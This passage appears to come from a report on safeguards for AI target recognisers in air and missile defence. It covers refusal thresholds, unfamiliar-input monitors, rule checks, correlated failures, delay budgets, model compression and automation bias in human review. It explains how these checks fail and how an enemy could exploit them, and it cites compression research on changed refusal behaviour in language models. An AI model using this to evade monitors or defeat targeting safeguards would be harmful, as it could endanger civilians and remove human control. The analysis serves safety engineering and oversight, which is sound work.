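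A crew that loses its recogniser can still use its other information to estimate the odds that a target is hostile, and compare them with the firing threshold. That threshold depends on how harmful it would be to fire on a target that isn't hostile or to hold fire on one that is.

| System | Cost of holding fire | Cost of firing | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed ship under missile attack, far from air routes | A missile may kill many of the crew | A returning friendly jet may be lost | Fire at very fast, very low contacts and hold fire on the rest |
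| Battery near an airliner route | An attacker may reach the defended area | Hundreds of passengers may die | Hold fire, except on objects with the speed and path of a ballistic missile |
| Strike drone looking for a launcher | The launcher may escape | People near a misidentified vehicle may die | Hold fire and return |

For the ship, perhaps nine in ten contacts at that speed and height are missiles, which is above even the 88 per cent threshold calculated earlier for a possible airliner. Near the air route, attackers may be one in thousands of aircraft. The default therefore has to be set for each contact, not for the whole system. Instead of firing, a ship can also turn, jam the missile's seeker or launch decoys, none of which would destroy an airliner.

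The drone is most like the train, but stopping it still needs some thought. The Department of Defense gives the example of an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat went into its preset safe state, which left it spinning until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch would have been one alternative.

### Refusal and unfamiliar inputs

A recogniser can refuse to classify an object when its best score is too low or its top two scores are too close. The system then passes the track to a person or another method. Refusal cannot catch a confident mistake, and it is least useful in a raid. Suppose a model refuses 10 per cent of tracks in clear weather and 50 per cent in heavy spray. With 40 tracks, the operator would have to resolve four in clear weather and 20 in spray. If all of them must be resolved within nine seconds, the operator has about two seconds for each track in clear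 weather and less than half a second in spray.

A monitor for unfamiliar input withholds a label when the input looks unlike the training data, even if the score is high. The National Academies recommend one for every learned component, along with a detector that checks whether conditions are within the approved limits. Engineers train that detector on examples of as many departures from the limits as they can collect, such as fog or hail. They then look for a threshold that catches nearly all departures without too many false alarms. The monitor and the detector both fail on departures that nobody thought to include.

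A monitor that always holds fire on unfamiliar objects would also let through a new type of enemy missile. An enemy who discovered this could alter an old missile so that it looks unfamiliar. The monitor should therefore trigger the default action for the situation, which may be to fire.

Johnson and colleagues also suggest "metacognition", in which an AI system diagnoses its own failures. This could help with detectable faults, such as a dead sensor or corrupted data. It is less promising for misidentifications, because a self-diagnosis based on the same image and training will probably miss the classifier's error.

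### Limits written as rules

Engineers can also put fixed rules around a learned model. Before launch, ordinary software checks that the target is in a permitted sector and that the time and the target's speed and height are within set limits. If any check fails, the software blocks the launch regardless of the model's score. The Department of Defense recommends a similar limit on target type, so that autonomous functions select and engage only targets that an authorised person has defined in advance.

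The department calls one version of this a "deterministic checkpoint". Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, and a simple rule has few inputs, so testers can check the rule more thoroughly than a neural network. For example, they can try one track just inside the sector and another just outside it.

Commanders can change some limits during a battle. According to the US Air Force, the commander of an area's air defences controls them partly through weapons control status (free, tight or hold) and fire control orders, and can delegate this authority down to the tactical level. An order to change from "free" to "tight" must reach the software as well as the crew, or the system will keep applying the old limits.

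Rules also depend on correct measurements and current lists. If a ship's navigation is wrong, its permitted sector is in the wrong place. An airliner may leave its corridor to avoid a storm. A limit on target type adds no protection if the learned model supplies the type. The limits themselves may also be badly chosen. A minimum speed of 600 m/s would protect every airliner, but it would also stop the ship from firing at a subsonic missile travelling at 306 m/s. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, by contrast, were broad enough to include a Tornado jet.

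### A second source

A system can require two sources of identification to agree before it fires. For example, it might need a "hostile" label from the radar recogniser and a data-link check that finds no friendly aircraft at that position. This reduces false hostile identifications, but the system misses more real threats. If each source wrongly clears 1 per cent of real missiles, and their errors are independent, requiring both to agree lets through about 2 per cent.

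The source may also be unavailable when the crew needs it. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), a group that campaigns for missile defence, blames the loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait on Kuwaiti F/A-18 operators working from a "disconnected national air picture". It says CENTCOM confirmed this, but CENTCOM does not appear to have published such a finding. If the account is right, the Kuwaitis lacked the shared display that might have shown the American jets as friendly.

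Losing a data source can become more dangerous if software treats the missing data as a negative answer. The software should record "no friendly aircraft at this position" and "no connection to the data link" as different values, and only the first should count as evidence that an aircraft is not friendly. The system also needs a rule for what to do when the connection is down. If that rule blocked every launch, an enemy could disarm the ship by jamming one link.

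### A simpler fallback

With run-time assurance, a simple monitor checks a complex function and switches to a verified substitute if the function leaves its safe limits. If a learned autopilot banks too steeply, the monitor can hand control to a basic autopilot that levels the wings. The Department of Defense cites an industry standard that describes this approach for unmanned aircraft. The department also wants safety-significant software kept separate from other software. Its example is a ground vehicle that runs its stability checks and its learned navigation on different processors.

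The method suits flying better than identification. An aircraft's instruments measure its bank angle, but no instrument measures allegiance, so a monitor cannot directly detect a wrong "hostile" label. It has to rely on indirect signs: a late answer, a label that changes from one second to the next, or a contradiction such as "fighter" on a track that replies as a civil aircraft. It would miss a wrong label that was prompt, steady and plausible.

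The fallback for a recogniser might be a short set of rules using speed, height, air corridors and IFF. Engineers can verify that the software applies these rules correctly, but the rules may still distinguish friend from enemy poorly. Patriot's hand-written rules would have seemed simple enough to serve as a fallback in 2003, yet the system misidentified friendly aircraft that year. Engineers therefore need to measure the fallback's own error rates under the conditions most likely to make the learned model fail.

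### Required sequences and aborts

A locked sequence prevents a launch until the system has completed checks in a set order. The system might have to confirm that the track is stable, interrogate the target, compare its position with air routes and friendly reports, and then receive the order to fire. The Department of Defense recommends at least two separate, validated messages in the proper sequence for safety-significant commands, and at least two independent features that can each prevent a weapon from firing.

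The lock stops a single faulty message from launching a missile and a hurried crew from skipping a step. But a completed step may still produce nothing useful, as when the aircraft being interrogated has broken IFF equipment. The pre-launch check reported on the Gettysburg could have failed this way. Every step also takes time, so crews will want a way to bypass the sequence in emergencies, and the lock will no longer protect anyone if they use that bypass routinely.

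After launch, a crew may still be able to abort by destroying the interceptor or steering it away, but some missiles, including many heat-seeking ones, cannot receive commands in flight. The Department of Defense considers an abort capability necessary when an unmanned system is about to engage a friendly target, but its operating rules call for one only "if appropriate and feasible".

Even with a working link, there is little time to abort an interceptor in flight. An interceptor averaging 850 m/s reaches a target 10 km away in about 12 seconds. If someone takes six seconds to recognise the mistake and three more to get the order through, about three seconds remain. At shorter ranges there may be no time. An abort also creates falling debris, and it wastes a shot if the target was a real missile after all.

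Commands can also arrive late. In another of the department's examples, a drone receives an order to fire just before it loses its link and heads back to base as planned. When the link returns, the drone and its weapons should be in the state the operators expect, but they may not be if the old firing order is still active. The department suggests limiting how long an undelivered message remains valid. It is usually better to discard an expired order to fire, but designers should be more reluctant to let an abort expire.

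### When checks fail together

Safeguards, like separately built recognisers, can fail together. Suppose two checks each wrongly accept a harmless object as hostile 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent, of cases. If the errors are correlated, the probability is

P(both wrong) = p² + r × p × (1 − p),

where p is the error rate of each check and r is the correlation between their errors. With r at 0.2, this gives 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.21 per cent. Out of 10,000 harmless objects, the pair would wrongly accept about 21 instead of one. Put another way, the second check would catch 79 per cent of the first one's errors, not 99 per cent.

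A shared fault that misleads both checks in one encounter in 500 is enough to produce a correlation of 0.2. If the correlation stayed at 0.2, making each check ten times more accurate would reduce joint errors only about tenfold, to 0.02 per cent, compared with a hundredfold if the errors were independent.

Military sources that look separate often share a cause:

| Shared cause | Checks that depend on it | Possible joint failure |
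|---|---|---|
| One radar | The learned label, the unfamiliar-input monitor, and the speed and height limits | Two aircraft cross, and all the checks use data from the wrong one |
| One data link | Friendly position reports and identities from other ships | The link fails and both disappear |
| One database | Two recognisers that use the same library of radar signals | Neither has an entry for a new type |
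| One training set | The main model and a second model meant to check it | Both learned to recognise launchers by the concrete under them |
| One matching step | IFF replies and friendly position reports | The software attaches both to the wrong track |

Sharing information makes batteries less isolated, but it can also give them a common source of error. Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* describes the US Army's Integrated Battle Command System, which fuses data from many sensors into one air picture and sends tracks to the launcher best placed to use them. This would help a battery as isolated as the Patriot batteries were in 2003. But a wrong label in the shared picture could reach every launcher at once. Three batteries displaying "hostile" might then seem to confirm one another when all three were repeating one identification. Sending each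 label with its origin would let crews and software count how many independent sources support it.

The Department of Defense recommends storing safety-significant data in more than one area of memory and comparing the copies before use. Comparing copies has a similar limit, because it detects data that changed in storage but not data that were already wrong when stored.

Correlation is hard to measure because joint errors are rare. A test of 1,000 trials with harmless objects would have about a one-in-eight chance of showing no joint error for the pair in the example, even with a correlation of 0.2. Testers can learn more by causing the shared faults on purpose. They can disconnect the data link, blind the radar or remove a type from the library, and count how many safeguards fail each time.

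### The delay budget

All of these checks take time before launch. The Department of Defense asks designers to ensure that delays in changing modes do not harm safety, and to consider an expiry time for every safety-significant command. It gives no figures in seconds, since those depend on the weapon and the threat.

The time budget below is for a ship facing the supersonic missile from the earlier example. The crew has nine seconds to launch if it wants to leave time for a second shot. All the times are invented. The worst case assumes that 40 tracks appear at once and the computer processes them one at a time.

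| Stage | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: enough radar looks to form a track | 1.5 s | 3.0 s |
| Transmission to the computer | 0.1 s | 1.0 s |
| Inference: running the learned model | 0.05 s | 2.0 s |
| Monitoring: running the automatic checks | 0.01 s | 0.4 s |
| Display | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Human response | 3.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Total | 4.9 s | 12.9 s |

The crew has four seconds to spare on typical figures but is almost four seconds late in the worst case, before counting any launcher delay. Inference takes only 0.05 seconds per track, but the last of 40 tracks waits two seconds. A navy that bought the system based on its average speed would not discover this problem until its first large raid.

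A raid fills the data link, lengthens the computer's queue and overloads the operator at the same time. Because these delays share a cause, they are more likely to peak together than independent delays would be, so it is reasonable to add their worst cases. Engineers should measure the whole chain under a simulated raid, on the hardware that will go to sea.

The ship could meet the nine-second limit by removing the human response, which would cut the worst case to 6.9 seconds. It could also keep the person and accept a single shot, for which the example allowed 21 seconds. American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, warns that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always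 in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Designers can try simpler ways to save time before that. The computer can process the closest and fastest tracks first and run independent checks in parallel. It can also stop waiting for the model after a set time and use the fallback. The Department of Defense similarly suggests a checkpoint that confirms whether the autonomous function is deciding quickly enough, with alternative actions ready if it is not.

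Sensor data can be out of date by the time it is used. An airliner at 250 m/s travels a kilometre in four seconds, so an old position report may match a different aircraft. The department recommends time-stamping sensor data used in target selection, which would let software reject reports that are too old.

### Smaller models for smaller computers

Engineers can compress a model to make it run faster or fit on a drone or missile. Quantization stores the model's numbers in fewer bits, and going from 32 bits to eight cuts the memory they need by three-quarters. Pruning removes connections or whole parts of the network that seem to contribute little.

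Either method changes the model's raw outputs slightly, which can be enough to change a decision. If the threshold for "hostile" is 0.90, an object that scored 0.89 in the original model may score 0.91 in the compressed one. Overall accuracy can hide many such changes. If the original model gets 9,500 of 10,000 test images right and the compressed model gets 9,450, the compressed model may have made 50 new mistakes, or it may have made 300 new mistakes and corrected 250 old ones. If most of those 300 were images of light aircraft, the compressed model would be much more dangerous even though its accuracy was almost the same.

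Research on language models has found changes of this kind. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites experiments in which quantization flipped 5 to 13.6 per cent of answers between right and wrong, although overall accuracy fell by less than 2 per cent. In related tests for social bias, answers the model was very uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites earlier work in which compressed networks differed from the originals on a narrow group of examples. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares studies, one of which explains the flips by the margin between competing answers. This fits the idea that close decisions change most.

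The effects of compression may also not grow smoothly with the amount applied. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined whether models that handle images and text still refused harmful requests after compression. Quantization to four bits preserved refusals better than one pruning method, which changed behaviour sharply somewhere between removing 30 and 50 per cent of the connections. Testing the model with 30 per cent removed would not have reliably predicted its behaviour with 50 per cent removed.

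None of these experiments involved a target recogniser, so their percentages may not carry over. Compression might change a small classifier with a few well-separated types very little. The mechanism still applies to any model with a threshold, and safeguards exist to catch the close calls. Compression can also shift the scores that trigger a refusal and the internal values that an unfamiliar-input monitor may use, so engineers should set those thresholds again on the smaller model.

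A useful test that takes little effort is to run both versions on the same recordings and list every track on which they disagree. Engineers do not need to know what each object was, so they can use large amounts of unlabelled data. Experts then examine only the disagreements, or 1,000 tracks if the versions differ on 0.1 per cent of a million. The comparison cannot find mistakes that both versions make, so the deployed version still needs its own error-free trials on the hardware it will use.

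It is less clear whether the rules require those trials. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires retesting after software changes. If a weapon was approved through a senior review, the directive also requires a new one when the algorithms differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. A developer could argue that a compressed model is the same algorithm with rounded numbers and so doesn't need a new review.

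ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a memo Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 forbids the services to repeat a safety review of the same counter-drone weapon for the same use "unless a material change creates new risk". Under the memo, commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Avoiding duplicate reviews is sensible while drones are killing soldiers, but someone has to decide whether compression counts as a material change. A list of the decisions that compression changed would be better evidence than two accuracy figures.

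The directive may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline for the update passed in early September, but no updated text appears to be public.

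## What a human check adds under time pressure

Automatic safeguards pass doubtful cases to a person, and commanders may want a person to approve every other target as well. This human check is one more safety barrier, and it has a failure rate that testers can measure:

wrong engagements = nominations × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that the operator accepts.

Suppose a model nominates 1,000 targets and ten of them are wrong. An operator who catches 90 per cent of the errors lets one through, and an operator who catches 30 per cent lets seven through. The records would look much the same in both cases, with a person approving every strike. The operator's acceptance rate also largely determines whether an advisory system belongs in a stricter control category.

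A high catch rate can be misleading on its own. If the first operator catches errors by distrusting every nomination, and so also rejects 20 per cent of the correct ones, 198 real targets are rejected. Testers therefore need to measure both the share of errors caught and the share of correct nominations rejected, and both can change with workload. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) measured both rates at four workloads, because busy people may skip steps or fail to finish. The system then used the rates to decide which cases to refer to the person. Only 18 people gave valid data in the first experiment and 14 in the second, so the study is more useful for its method than for its numbers.

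### How long each review can take

A team that reviews 1,000 targets in 24 hours without breaks has about 86 seconds for each. If twenty teams split the targets, they have about 29 minutes for each.

| Nominations in 24 hours | One team | Five teams | Twenty teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 7 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 86 seconds | 6 minutes |

Readers can therefore infer little about the quality of review from the number of targets per day unless they also know the number of reviewers. Keeping twenty teams working around the clock takes about 60 crews on eight-hour shifts. If one commander must personally approve every strike, that commander has only 86 seconds for each, however many teams prepared the files.

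Targets also arrive unevenly. If half of the 1,000 come in during four hours, twenty teams sharing the work have under ten minutes for each target, and a single team has 29 seconds. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot choosing from a list that a drone's AI produces rapidly might overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as an enemy. This warning is consistent with the short review times calculated here, but it is based on argument rather than measurement.

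Extra teams do not help against a single missile. The ship's delay budget allowed three to six seconds for the human response, which is enough time to read a label and press a button but probably not to check whether the label is right.

### How often people accept a wrong answer

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two simulated drone-strike experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify it as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answer, and they then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but they didn't know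 that it disagreed with them at random half of the time.

When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Their accuracy on those trials fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online. People still gave way 65 per cent of the time to a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box, so the robot's humanlike qualities were not the main cause.

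Holbrook and colleagues say that the task bears no resemblance to military procedure, and they did not recruit a military sample. Participants also had no deadline for the decision. But they could check the robot only against a fading memory, so the study is a fair test of one situation, in which an operator has full authority to refuse and almost no evidence of their own.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task closer to combat identification. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, and gave them ten or seven seconds for each. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave a recommendation that was right or wrong at random. People changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the predicted rate of changing an answer was 20 per cent for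 those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those who knew most. A moderate background in AI seems to be worse than very little, although the differences are small.

These rates include both useful corrections and new mistakes. The participants were also poor at the task, getting an average of 2.65 out of five practice aircraft right, or 53 per cent, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. Taking advice was therefore often sensible for them.

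Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the 2022 public sample of similar age and education. On the easier trials, where people could see enough to check the advice, wrong AI advice led cadets to switch to the wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 12) and civilians about 18 per cent (15 to 21).

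The 8 per cent figure understates the share of machine errors that the cadets let through, because a wrong label also gets past someone who has independently made the same mistake and so has nothing to change. The trial counts suggest that the study included such cases and scored them as not following the advice. In practice rounds, cadets were wrong 23 per cent of the time and civilians 48 per cent. If each group's error rate was the same in the timed trials, cadets would have ended up agreeing with about 31 per cent of the machine's errors, and civilians with about 66 per cent.

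The same problem affects the study's figure for "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice. The figure was about 45 per cent in both groups, but it appears to include people who were already right and kept their answer, so it is weak evidence that the cadets distrusted good advice.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, knew more about AI, and took part three years later. The difference remained after adjusting for practice accuracy and AI background, so those two factors are less likely to be the whole explanation.

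### What time pressure and fatigue do

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people online whether two photographs showed the same person, and removed the photographs after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered alone, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and then answered again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

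The system improved people's accuracy most in the two-second trials, when they most needed help. But when the system was wrong, it lowered their accuracy at every time limit. On average, people using the system did worse than the system alone. Each person saw only six of its errors, too few to estimate precisely how often people catch them. An earlier version of the experiment found the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

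The speed of the machine's answer may also matter. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), instant but misleading guidance under high workload reduced average individual accuracy to 50 per cent, compared with 87 per cent when instant guidance was correct. Reviewers who have all seen the same wrong label do not provide independent checks, and combining the answers of eight people in simulated teams raised accuracy to only 74 per cent, compared with 99 per cent with correct guidance.

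Experts resist bad advice better than novices, but they still follow some of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The system was simulated, and a real product that was wrong so often would probably lose its users' trust.

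The most relevant study of trained military operators is Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*. It tested 36 active-duty personnel with formal training in searching sonar images for threats on the sea floor. They stayed awake for more than 24 hours and in that time did one search session without help and three with automatic cues, which sometimes marked harmless objects and missed real threats.

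The cues did not improve detection while the operators were alert. With the cues, accuracy held steady as the operators tired, but their confidence became a less reliable sign of whether they were right, and they grew more confident in their false alarms. The study included no session without cues late in the 24 hours, so it cannot show that the cues prevented a decline. The finding about confidence is more worrying for a weapons crew, because a tired operator whose commander asks "are you sure?" may firmly confirm a target that is not there.

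### How far the results carry over

None of these experiments combined trained weapons operators, an engagement deadline and a model that is occasionally wrong. The sonar operators had no engagement deadline, and the participants who had only seconds to decide were cadets or civilians.

People accept many wrong answers from a machine when they are unsure themselves. Studies have found this in students, online volunteers and radiologists, and it is probably true of air-defence operators too, though the exact rates probably differ. A trained operator knows the task far better than an online volunteer who scores 53 per cent, and should catch more errors. But the operator may also have watched the system be right for months, and may be exhausted or under fire.

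Another difference is that the advice in the two aircraft studies was wrong about half of the time, while a fielded model might be wrong once in 100 nominations. People tend to stop looking for rare errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If so, improving the model would also weaken the check. For example, if the model's error rate fell from 1 to 0.5 per cent but the share of errors the operator catches fell from 90 to 70 per cent, wrong engagements would rise from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000 nominations.

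### Giving the operator a real chance to disagree

Operators benefit most from information that the model didn't use. An operator who sees only the same blurred image can only judge it again, and may find it hard for the same reasons the model did. The call to air traffic control at the imaginary air base could expose a wrong label even if the radar, the classifier and the display all supported it.

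A popular proposal is to make operators commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues list related "cognitive forcing" measures, such as a compulsory period of thought or advice that appears only on request, and cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. The proposal is worth trying, but it does not fully solve the problem. Holbrook's participants committed to an answer first and still abandoned it more than half of the time. The extra step would also use up most of a nine-second decision.

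The independent check takes time. If calling air traffic control takes 40 seconds, the call fits in an 86-second review but not in a 17-second one. Engineers could measure how long the check takes and limit the rate of nominations so that reviewers have time to do it. Otherwise reviewers will have to skip steps to keep up, probably starting with those that rarely change the answer.

An operator needs more than a button to have real authority to refuse. Holbrook's robot stressed that the decision belonged to the participant, but this made little difference. In a real unit, an operator may have to justify refusals to a superior but not acceptances. If the system also fires when nobody answers, an overloaded operator in effect approves every target they don't get to in time.

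A second person's advice does not necessarily prevent errors. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months, then gave them a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. After the adviser's recommendation, 48 per cent changed their judgement, with almost the same rate for robot and human advisers. The cadets were making a moral choice rather than identifying a target, but the result suggests that a colleague who has already accepted a machine's wrong label could pass the error on.

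Supervisors can look for signs that the check has stopped working. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. The paper offers a framework but no data. If, for example, 1 per cent of nominations are wrong, an operator who accepts 300 in a row has a 95 per cent chance of having accepted at least one error. Such a run doesn't prove carelessness, because the model may be more accurate than expected, but it is a good reason to re-examine some of the 300.

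Operators also need practice on cases where the machine is wrong. Patriot crews had learned to trust their system without enough of this practice. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got every practice aircraft wrong. Skill at the task seems to help, which is an argument for letting operators identify some targets without the machine to maintain that skill.

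Trainees would see very few model errors unless instructors made them much more common in training than in service. But someone trained on a model that is wrong 30% of the time may reject too many correct outputs from one that is wrong 1% of the time. Planting a few errors in long, otherwise ordinary exercises would take more time but give trainees a more realistic sense of how often to doubt the model.

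### Explanations and confidence displays

The evidence is mixed on whether operators make better decisions when the display shows the model's confidence and the reasons for it. Most of this evidence is indirect.

People who know the task can evidently use information about an AI adviser's reliability, which is a reason to show it to them. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing, while the civilians of similar age hardly distinguished between the two. In the full public sample, people with the best practice scores followed a well-tested AI about 20 per cent of the time and a less tested one about 16 per cent.

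However, the adviser's description in these experiments was unrelated to whether a particular answer was right. Anyone who relied more on the "tested" adviser would have accepted more of its errors as well as more of its good advice, even though it was reasonable to trust the description. A badly calibrated model would mislead skilled operators in the same way, especially about unfamiliar objects.

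People's confidence in their own judgments is also easily swayed. Participants became about 16 percentage points more confident when Holbrook's robot agreed with them, although its agreement was random. A display showing "98 per cent hostile" could therefore make an operator feel sure without adding to what they know about the target.

A confidence display might work better if it showed operators what to check instead of encouraging them to agree. It could mark the few tracks where sources conflict, or show "no IFF reply, data link down" beside the score so that the operator knows what is missing. Johnson (2022), in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, proposes an aid that detects when its output is uncertain, alerts the operator and returns to manual operation. Such an aid would suit a 29-minute review better than a missile raid.

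Explanations have a similar problem, because they can make a wrong answer more persuasive as well as give people a reason to look again. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were simplistic or took a lot of mental effort could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

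At four words a second, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds to read, which is longer than the whole decision against a supersonic missile. Larwood and colleagues list advice that the operator cannot understand in time as a failure in its own right, and point out that it can lead people either to ignore the aid or to obey it without understanding. For very short decisions, a picture of the flight path against the air route would probably help more than a sentence.

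### When a person does worse than the model

Requiring a human check assumes that the human improves the result. People misidentify targets too, as the crew of the Vincennes did. The cadets got almost a quarter of their practice aircraft wrong with no time limit, and Hua and colleagues report that the average person makes errors 20 to 30 per cent of the time in standard tests with unfamiliar faces. In their experiment, accepting every answer the system gave was the best available policy.

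This objection is serious, and its force depends on the costs of the two mistakes. The check reduces the total harm only if

Cw ÷ Cm > correct nominations rejected ÷ wrong nominations stopped,

where Cw is again the cost of hitting a wrong target and Cm the cost of sparing a real threat.

Suppose ten of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and the operator stops seven of them but also rejects 5 per cent of the correct ones, or about 50. The check is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than about seven times as bad as a missed target. In the earlier example of a launcher beside houses, a wrong strike was ten times as bad, so the check is worthwhile. For a ship under attack far from any air route, missing a missile was 20 times as bad as shooting down a jet by mistake, so the same check would do more harm than good.

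If the model improved so that only one nomination in 1,000 was wrong, the same operator's check would stop 0.7 wrong strikes and still reject 50 real targets. A wrong strike would then have to be about 71 times as bad as rejecting a real target for the check to be worthwhile. A sufficiently good model could therefore make a mediocre check hard to justify on these grounds, even for strikes on land. Law and policy may still require human judgement whatever the error rates. Analysts can often look at a rejected target again the next day, so it is not always lost.

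An operator who is right 80 per cent of the time can still improve the results of a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, if the model's errors are obvious to a person and the operator leaves its other answers alone. In the published comparison, soldiers recognised tanks more often than Maven did, but the figures don't show how many of Maven's mistakes the soldiers would have caught.

A fair test of the human check would give the same recorded encounters, with true identities known only to the testers, to the model alone, trained crews alone, and crews with the model, all under combat deadlines. Testers would count false hostiles and missed hostiles separately for each group. A fourth group, with the model and one independent source of information, would show whether the crew's judgement or the extra evidence accounted for any difference. The recordings should include the conditions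 hardest for the model, such as a broken IFF set or a new type of aircraft, or the comparison will favour the model.

The test takes a long time because errors are rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a crew catches at least 90 per cent of the model's mistakes, testers need to see it catch 29 in a row. If the model is wrong once in 100 nominations, that means about 2,900 nominations, or 70 hours of continuous work at 86 seconds each. Testers could save time by planting extra errors, but this might make the crew more watchful than it would be at war. They could also divide the work among 30 crews, but this would measure only the average catch rate, which could hide a crew that accepts almost everything. Retraining the model changes which mistakes it makes, so testers would then have to measure the catch rate again.
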